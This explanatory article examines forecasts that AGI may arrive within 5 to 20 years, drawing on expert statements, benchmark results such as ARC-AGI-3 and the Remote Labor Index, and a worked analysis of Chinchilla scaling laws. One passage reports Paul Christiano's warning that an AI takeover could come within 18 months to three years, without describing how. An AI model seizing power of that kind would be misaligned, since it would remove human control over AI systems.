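# Could AGI arrive within 5 to 20 years? The evidence from capability jumps and scaling laws

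## What is being forecast, and where does the 5-to-20-year range come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which does one job well, an AGI could do nearly any job that people do by thinking, including jobs its makers never had in mind. Forecasts of its arrival are almost as old as AI research. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

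In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both publicly estimated that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, much sooner than they had previously thought. Their opinion carried weight because they had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI.

### What Hinton and Bengio said

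Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. That week, The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023) quoted a Twitter post in which he wrote: "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence." His earlier estimate had been 30 to 50 years. He was predicting when digital intelligence would overtake people, which is a higher bar than matching them, and he added that he might be totally wrong. In a longer interview that Technology Times carried, he gave the same range but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. He gave similar numbers for AGI by name when he spoke to NPR. Musto reported for Fox News that in those remarks he shortened his old estimate of 30 to 50 years to "Maybe only five years".

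He used to be warier of giving dates. In March 2016, just after a Google DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go, an interviewer asked him when machines would have human-level abilities. "More than five years," he said, according to Business Insider. He refused to go further because he didn't think anyone could see much beyond five years, which is where his 2023 range begins.

In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had previously expected human-level AI in somewhere between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades plausible (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). He said that Hinton and LeCun agreed. He defined human-level AI as systems "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". The next month, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic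 Risks*, he gave a more precise estimate of "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". This most naturally means a 90% probability that human-level AI arrives within that range. He did not say how the remaining 10% is divided between earlier and later dates.

Hinton and Bengio gave the same range with nearly opposite levels of confidence. In an early 2024 lecture that Analytics India Magazine reported, Hinton gave a probability of 0.5 that AI gets smarter than people within 20 years. That leaves as much probability after the range as within it. Hinton may be less confident partly because he was forecasting a higher level of capability, but citing the two as a single expert forecast of "5 to 20 years" leaves out either his doubt or Bengio's confidence.

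Their reasons differed too. Hinton had long believed that neural networks were inferior to brains, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* describes him changing his mind after watching five years of progress. He came to think that digital intelligence was probably better, largely because many copies of a system can learn from different data at once and share what they learn. Bengio's account starts with the chatbot ChatGPT. He looked for its failures when it came out and found some, but grew steadily more impressed over a month or two. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, moved him further. It was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, yet Bengio thought its design probably had no fundamental changes, only more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) and longer training on more or better data. People who repeat his number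 tend to leave out another reason, which is that he had spent over two years on a new training method of his own that he hoped would close the remaining gap in reasoning.

Hinton has since moved towards the near end of the range. Fortune (2025) reported that he told CNN in December 2025 that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. By October 2026 he was warning that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a podcast interview. He was giving governments a deadline, not predicting when AGI would arrive. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he said at a public lecture in Toronto in November that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than he had ever believed.

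Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and the other speaker at that event, gave the three-year warning about the risk of an AI takeover that some coverage credited to Hinton. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) reports that Hinton had been telling people AI might become smarter than us within perhaps 10 years, and that he found it frightening to hear Christiano speak of 18 months.

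Each of these forecasts needs a starting year, because a range that people keep restating from the present can never turn out wrong. Hinton and Bengio spoke in 2023, so their range runs from 2028 to 2043. Someone who says "5 to 20 years" at the end of 2026 means 2031 to 2046. Hinton's "perhaps within 10 years", counted from 2026, ends in 2036, seven years before his original range does. Christiano's 18 months would end in May 2028, five years after Hinton's post.

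### What would count as AGI

The forecasters defined AGI differently, so they were not all predicting the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, collects the definitions in use. Language models drafted most of the paper, and the researchers then checked and revised the text. Four of the definitions matter most for the forecast dates.

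To see how much they differ, imagine a system that does the desk work of an average accountant, programmer or paralegal, but has no body and forgets each project once the project is over.

| Definition of AGI | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Performs most economically valuable work at or above human level | Arguably yes if only desk work counts; doubtful if building, nursing and driving count too |
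| Outperforms people at every task | No: it cannot fix a pipe, and at a desk it is only average |
| Matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | No: the missing body does not matter, but average work falls short |
| Matches a well-educated adult across all the core areas of cognition | No: it has almost no long-term memory |

The system is the same in every row. A company could call it AGI on the day it shipped, and a critic could deny that it was, even if they agreed on everything the system does.

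The definition by areas of cognition, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. It splits general intelligence into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. The definition by economic value is less precise because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

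The same label can also refer to very different thresholds. The phrase "high-level machine intelligence" appears in the RAND report with two meanings: machines that outperform people at every task, and machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Wording can greatly affect forecasts. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence.

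Bengio used slightly different terms in another statement to the Senate. He described AGI as systems that match or surpass people "in most or all knowledge work", and gave the estimate of all three Turing Award winners as a few years to a few decades. "A few decades" is longer than the "couple of decades" in his July testimony, so the far end of the range was never precise.

A forecast also depends on what has to happen by the date. Hinton and Bengio were talking about capability, which can exist inside one company well before customers use it, and customers can use it for years before it shows up in wages or productivity. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gains came two to four decades later. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist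 who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### How a language model is made

Both men changed their minds because of large language models, and the argument about dates depends on how companies build these models. A language model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers.

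The first and longest-established stage is **pretraining**. The developer gathers a huge amount of text from websites, books and computer code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. As this is repeated over trillions of tokens, the average error, or loss, falls. A model that has absorbed some chemistry predicts chemistry textbooks better, so training favours parameters that encode chemistry without anyone programming it in.

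The result is a **base model**, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

**Post-training** covers everything after that. People write example answers for the model to imitate, or they rate its answers and further training shifts it towards the ones they preferred. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and receives a reward for success. A computer can often check the result, so this training can run at great scale without a person marking each attempt.

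Developers can also use compute after training. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more **test-time compute** than one that answers immediately, and usually does better on hard problems. Unlike training compute, test-time compute is needed again for every question.

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In 2023, "scaling" mostly meant using more compute and data in pretraining. The word now also covers post-training and test-time compute, so "scaling has stalled" can be true of pretraining while scaling the other two still improves models.

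OpenAI's GPT series is the usual yardstick. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in mid-2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with further versions since.

### The argument for the range

Neither Hinton nor Bengio derived his range from a calculation. The case that people usually make for it has four premises:

1. Tasks keep leaving the list of what AI cannot do.
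2. A leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may happen again.
3. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's loss to its size, its data and its compute, make such leaps predictable.
4. If scaling stops working, progress has to wait for a new paradigm: a way of building AI that differs from today's language models as much as they differ from what came before.

The easiest premise to illustrate is that the list of tasks AI cannot do is shrinking. GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten, as Bengio told the Senate. Four years later, similar but larger systems could write software. This past progress is evidence about the date of AGI only if the remaining tasks are of the same kind as those AI can now do.

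Scaling laws also leave a gap, because they predict loss, the average error in guessing the next token, while AGI depends on which tasks a system can do. Forecasters have to look outside the formulas to link a slightly lower loss to an ability such as writing a competent legal brief.

None of the four premises includes a number of years. Getting from "another leap may come" to "5 to 20 years" also requires assuming how many leaps are left and how long each takes. Nearly three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. At that pace, the range amounts to a guess that AGI will take about two to seven more leaps of that size. Nobody in 2023 had a way to measure how many were left. If leaps came faster or fewer were needed, AGI would arrive sooner, even with the same four premises.

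Hinton and Bengio disagreed about whether a new paradigm was needed. In his July testimony, Bengio reported that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while he and LeCun believed that something to do with reasoning was still missing. Bengio still gave the same timeline as Hinton because he thought researchers could be close to finding the missing piece. The failure of scaling would therefore have weakened Hinton's forecast more than Bengio's, which already relied on a breakthrough coming soon.

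## Which tasks can AI still not do, and what does a shrinking list show?

Critics often name tasks that they say language models will never do, and later models have often done them. The first premise of the case for AGI within 5 to 20 years is that AI will learn to do the remaining tasks too, because it has already learned so many. On this argument, a system that can do all of them is an AGI.

A shrinking list of tasks that AI can't do is weak evidence by itself that AGI is near. Models rarely lose an ability for good, so any list that nobody adds to will shrink, even if progress is very slow. A shorter list is meaningful evidence only if AI managed the tasks sooner than well-informed people expected, and if the remaining tasks are similar to the ones it can already do.

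### Predictions that failed

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He argued that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move and explaining the role of friction.

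LeCun seems to have underestimated how much physical knowledge text contains. People rarely write down that objects on a table move when the table is pushed, but they write a great deal about trays, carts and earthquakes, and a model predicts this text better if its parameters encode how supported objects move. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. He had spent at least ten years trying to get prediction to work for video.

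He still holds the broader view. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need some common sense and planning. He now points to robots, none of which can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, The Decoder reports. He was always talking about grasping how the physical world works, and the earlier question about the table was a simple test of that, so it would be a little unfair to say he has changed his standard. The test was too easy because a system can answer the question in words without being able to handle a plate.

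Forecasting misses in mathematics are larger and better documented. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked 1,580 people who had published at top AI venues when AI would reach various milestones (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). One milestone was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). The median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

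AI solved a Millennium problem in less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, so Claude did not work entirely alone, but the forecast was still out by 28 years.

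By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of open problems besides these two. Few people had predicted anything of the kind. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

He gave such a low number partly because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that call for a new idea. The standard test of the first kind is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, the same month as the Navier–Stokes result. So if there was such a gap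 in mathematics, AI went from solving the first kind of problem to solving the second within months.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisers of an AI reasoning contest credit the year's models with an ability to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Formalising a problem means stating it so exactly that a machine can recognise a solution. Mathematicians did that for the Riemann hypothesis long ago, but nobody has done it for most human work.

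Collections of failed predictions are also biased. People remember LeCun's table because he was wrong, but nobody keeps a list of the "AI can't do this" claims that held up. Overly optimistic predictions have failed too, starting with Herbert Simon's in 1965. The survey is better evidence than the LeCun anecdote because the researchers gave dates before anyone knew the outcome.

### What is still on the list

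**Long jobs.** METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This "time horizon" always comes with a success rate, because a model that usually completes a two-hour programming task will still sometimes fail a ten-minute one. The longest time horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts, skilled amateur forecasters and members of the public it surveyed that spring all expected between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. According to Todd, a model had reached 3 hours before the end of April, and his forecast of 6 hours by December looked on track in October.

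An 80% success rate is still a low standard for work that nobody checks. If a week's project consists of ten three-hour jobs that must all come out right, an AI that succeeds at each with 80% probability will complete the project about one time in nine. At 98% per job, it will complete the project about four times in five. Both figures assume that failures are independent and that nothing catches them, so an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better.

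**Paid remote work.** The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete a freelance job, from the client's brief to the finished product. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's for the same brief, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

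The human baseline is 100% by definition, which slightly overstates human performance because a second freelancer would not always match the first. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, the highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also lists Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what AI could do by December 2026.

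The agents scored low even though each had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. Most of the failures were poorly finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 produced one that looked good at first, but the evaluators found that its prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of the model.

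The results also complicate METR's approach, because on these projects an AI's success rate does not fall as the job gets longer for a human. The models can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. So a longer time horizon in software does not translate directly into a longer one for remote work in general.

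**Handling unfamiliar environments** was on every critic's list of things AI could not do in the spring of 2026, and had nearly dropped off by the autumn. ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, uses puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that models had trouble with. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets a turn-based game on a grid with no instructions, and has to work out the controls and the goal by acting, then plan a route to that goal. When the test launched on 25 March, humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind it.

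Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had guessed that even when AI could finish the games, it would need many more moves than people. To check this, it had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded their median number of moves on each level. In the second set-up, with reasoning effort at its maximum, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels.

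| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December scores come from Faisal, who also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard set-up with 81.2%. The columns differ in what a model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI found in July that turning on these two settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With them on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

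So most of the remaining gap seems to come from memory, and note-keeping can close a good part of it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running a freely available model on a single graphics card with no internet access. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and nobody trained the model on the test games. ARC Prize still thinks that a true AGI should manage with the standard set-up. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it warned at the launch that top scores on the test would not prove that. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most situations in life.

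**Physical skill.** Robotics has no widely accepted counterpart to these tests, with a human baseline and a leaderboard that includes all the leading systems. This is partly because every trial needs a real robot in a real room, and laboratories use different machines. Companies publish demonstrations instead. In April 2025, the firm Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, with frequent mistakes. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a chore at least once. LeCun presumably wants a robot that clears the dinner table every evening in any house, and neither he nor the companies have published a figure for how far off that is.

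By definitions that cover only cognitive tasks, including Bengio's, a clumsy robot does not stand in the way of AGI.

### Are the remaining tasks of the same kind?

The most serious weakness in the argument from the shrinking list is that the list heavily over-represents the kinds of human work that current methods do best. Critics name tasks that are easy to state and score, since otherwise nobody could show the critics to be wrong. Such tasks also tend to make good training material, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt, so AI will master them first. Mathematics in Lean is the extreme case.

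The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators for its Remote Labor Index with an AI judge, which it tuned on older models' work until the judge's pass rate matched the humans'. On newer models' work, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33%. To catch the fake bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, a kind of computer use that agents are bad at. An AI that can't tell good work from bad also can't provide a reliable reward for training.

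But performance on this hard-to-grade work rose sixfold in eight months. If progress depended entirely on automatic checking, the automation rate should have stayed very low. The judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order, even though it exaggerated their scores, and a ranking is somewhat useful as a training signal.

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), points the same way. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 job tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The results showed AI improving gradually on most tasks rather than jumping suddenly on a narrow set. This supports the inference, because a task can stay on the "cannot do" list while performance on it steadily improves, so the list hides much of the progress. The sample is limited, though, to text-based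 tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt.

In their Epoch AI review of the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance project comes with a brief, a price and an end, while an employee often has to work out what the brief should be and remember what a client said months earlier.

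Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts the index with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. GDPval covers more of the labour market, but it gives the AI detailed instructions and leaves out most of the context a worker would need. The index uses the vaguer instructions that freelance clients give. This difference may partly explain why OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree so much about how much remote work AI could automate.

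AI's test scores have risen more than its effect on the economy. Among the forecasts Todd checked, one that held up was that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. At the end of 2025, workers were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, which was more than most forecasters had expected but still a small share. Slow adoption explains some of this, so the limited economic effect is weak evidence about what AI can do. It is stronger evidence against treating test scores as a measure of how much work AI is doing.

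People on both sides also change the standards. Critics replace tasks that AI can now do with harder ones, and ARC Prize does this deliberately. It reported at the end of 2025 that the best commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winning entry in its 2026 contest scored 91.25%. A fourth version of the test, aimed at inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. But ARC Prize has also made one standard easier to meet. It first compared players of ARC-AGI-3 with the second-best human on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* concluded that this rewarded luck, since one unlucky early choice could put the best score out of reach. Its comparison with Astra uses the median person instead, which is fairer.

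The last tasks may be the hardest. If AI masters the easy tasks first, future progress will be slower than past progress. Todd, however, admits that he mistook small early gains for slow progress because he had not appreciated that, on a trend of steady doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The Remote Labor Index shows why neither a low score nor a rapid rise reliably predicts when AI will automate remote work. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, doubling every three months. At that pace it would reach 100% in another eight months, around early 2027, but it almost certainly won't, because the last projects on any test are the ones every earlier model has failed, and scores tend to flatten near the ceiling. Still, anyone who concluded from the 2.5% score in late 2025 that automating remote work was decades away would have had no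 better grounds than the surveyed researchers had for predicting 2054.

### A list fixed in advance

Writing down the whole list of abilities before the results come in is one way to keep the standard for AGI from shifting. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, does this with a score that covers ten areas, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The areas come from the theory of human intelligence that underlies many modern IQ tests.

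GPT-4 scored 27 points, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57. If scores kept rising at that rate, they would reach 100 in early 2029. That is near the start of the 5-to-20-year range if it is counted from 2023, and nearly three years before the start if it is counted from the end of 2026.

Extrapolating from the total scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a poor way to predict progress, because the gains were uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-4 had also scored zero there, so the scores give no trend for predicting when models will gain this ability. A model's parameters do not change while it works, so it retains nothing from one task to the next unless other software supplies a record.

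The score also leaves out most of what happened next. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in August 2025, before AI had solved any Millennium problem, so no later result could have raised its mathematics score. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, which is appropriate for deciding whether a system is an AGI by this definition. But it doesn't measure abilities far beyond that level, which could matter a great deal if they helped researchers fix the weak spots.

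Engineers can now work around AI's missing memory in ways that the scoring rules don't credit. Hendrycks and colleagues call very long inputs and similar workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a missing ability without supplying it. Frieder's agents used one such contortion, files of confirmed rules, to learn unfamiliar games. If well-kept files earned full marks for storing memories, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 67 points without any change to the model.

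## What do scaling laws predict?

When developers increase a language model's size, data and compute together, its loss falls regularly enough that they can often predict it before they start training. This is the only premise behind the 5-to-20-year range (2028 to 2043, counted from 2023) that is expressed in equations. Test scores are harder to extrapolate because tests have ceilings and people keep replacing them.

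A model's loss on a token is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, with the minus sign dropped. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69. At 1% the loss is 4.6, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers report the average loss over a very large number of tokens.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss follows a power law in each of three variables (parameters, training tokens and compute) as long as the other two aren't limiting performance. Under a power law, each doubling of a variable lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which was about 5% for parameters. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

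The design of the model mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. So developers could expect a bigger model of the same kind to be better, which is a large part of why companies were willing to spend so much on scale.

Size, data and compute are linked by a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

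During training, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the scaling laws hold, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. There are now some candidate theories. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu argues that models store many more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other, and that this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width. He thinks extra layers help mainly by averaging out errors.

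### Bigger models or more data?

With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they suggested a model about 5 times larger and a little under twice the data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

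Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

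They also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from a finite number of parameters, and the third is that from finite data. Together these two terms are the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

According to the formula, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. With unrounded constants, its limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added about 0.22. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.09 and 0.14. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by less than its additional data lowered it.

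Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for why Kaplan's team had got such a different answer turned out to be mostly wrong. They blamed the schedule that makes adjustments smaller as training goes on, which Kaplan's team had not matched to the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which describes how fast the best model size (N) grows with compute (C).

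| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | about 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up phase, which was too long for small models | about 0.60 |
| Also match the schedule to each run (Hoffmann's explanation) | about 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with no such schedule | 0.50 to 0.52 |

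(Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and an adjustment for inefficient training brought it down to the 0.73 that people usually quote.)

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached much the same answer with algebra. It took Hoffmann's formula, left out the parameters that Kaplan's team had left out, considered only models as small as Kaplan's, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The omitted parameters are a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a big one. So a choice about which parameters to count, which mattered only for small models, led developers to train very large ones badly for about two years, even though the curves fitted the data closely.

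### What 100 times the compute buys

Suppose a developer has Chinchilla's budget, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and multiplies it by 100.

1. Since C ≈ 6ND, the product of N and D must also grow 100-fold.
2. When the developer divides compute in the best way, the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion, so both must shrink by the same factor. With the published exponents (0.3392 and 0.2849 before rounding), that happens if N grows 8.2 times and D grows 12.2 times.
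3. The size term then shrinks by a factor of 8.2^0.3392, which is 2.04. The data term shrinks by 12.2^0.2849, which is also 2.04.
4. The reducible loss therefore falls to 1/2.04, or 49%, of what it was.

The reducible loss is proportional to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). The published exponents give γ = 0.155, so each halving of the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ), or about 88, times as much compute.

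But the published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitted the formula again. They were suspicious because the original margins of error were so narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The old constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The new constants give about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods.

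The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which makes γ = 0.178. Here is what each version predicts if the developer divides the compute in the best way:

| Compute | Loss, published constants | Reducible part | Loss, refitted constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 1.918 | 0.224 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 100 times as much | 1.803 | 0.110 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
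| 10,000 times as much | 1.747 | 0.054 | 1.848 | 0.030 |

With the refit, 100 times the compute cuts the reducible loss to 44% of its starting value, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute instead of 88. But the refit also has a higher floor, so there is less loss to remove, and the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088 instead of 0.114.

Either way, the total loss falls by only 4% to 6%. By the published constants, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right next token rises from 14.7% to 16.5%. A perfect model would reach only 18.4%. Someone in 2020 who knew only these numbers about language models would probably not have guessed that the improvement was worth billions of dollars.

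### Where the formula stops working

No amount of training can remove E, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which colour follows "My favourite colour is". Researchers have only estimated E, by fitting it together with the other constants, which is why the estimate changed from 1.69 to 1.82. E also depends on the text and on how the developer splits that text into tokens.

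A model whose loss is near its floor can still get better at useful tasks. In 2020, Tom Henighan and colleagues fitted similar laws to models of images, video and mathematics. According to a commenter on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, they found that when they retrained these models to classify things, performance kept improving as the original loss approached its floor.

The formula is also only a fit to particular experiments. Apart from Gopher and Chinchilla, Hoffmann's models had at most about 16 billion parameters, with none in between to check the curve. The team noticed a slight bend in their results at high compute and left it for future work. The best split between model size and data was slightly different for computer code. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly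 different conclusions. It also found that papers often omit the details needed to check them.

Predictions get less accurate the further they go beyond the data. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. The paper proposes a formula that fits better, but in one of the comparisons its errors far outside the range were nearly as large as Chinchilla's. The 10,000-fold row in the table above therefore deserves much less trust than the 100-fold row.

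Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws had to break down somewhere. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. They speculated that models might by then have extracted everything they reliably could from text. Hoffmann's recipe mostly avoids the contradiction because it uses far more data, so the apparent limit on language models was largely a result of Kaplan's recipe.

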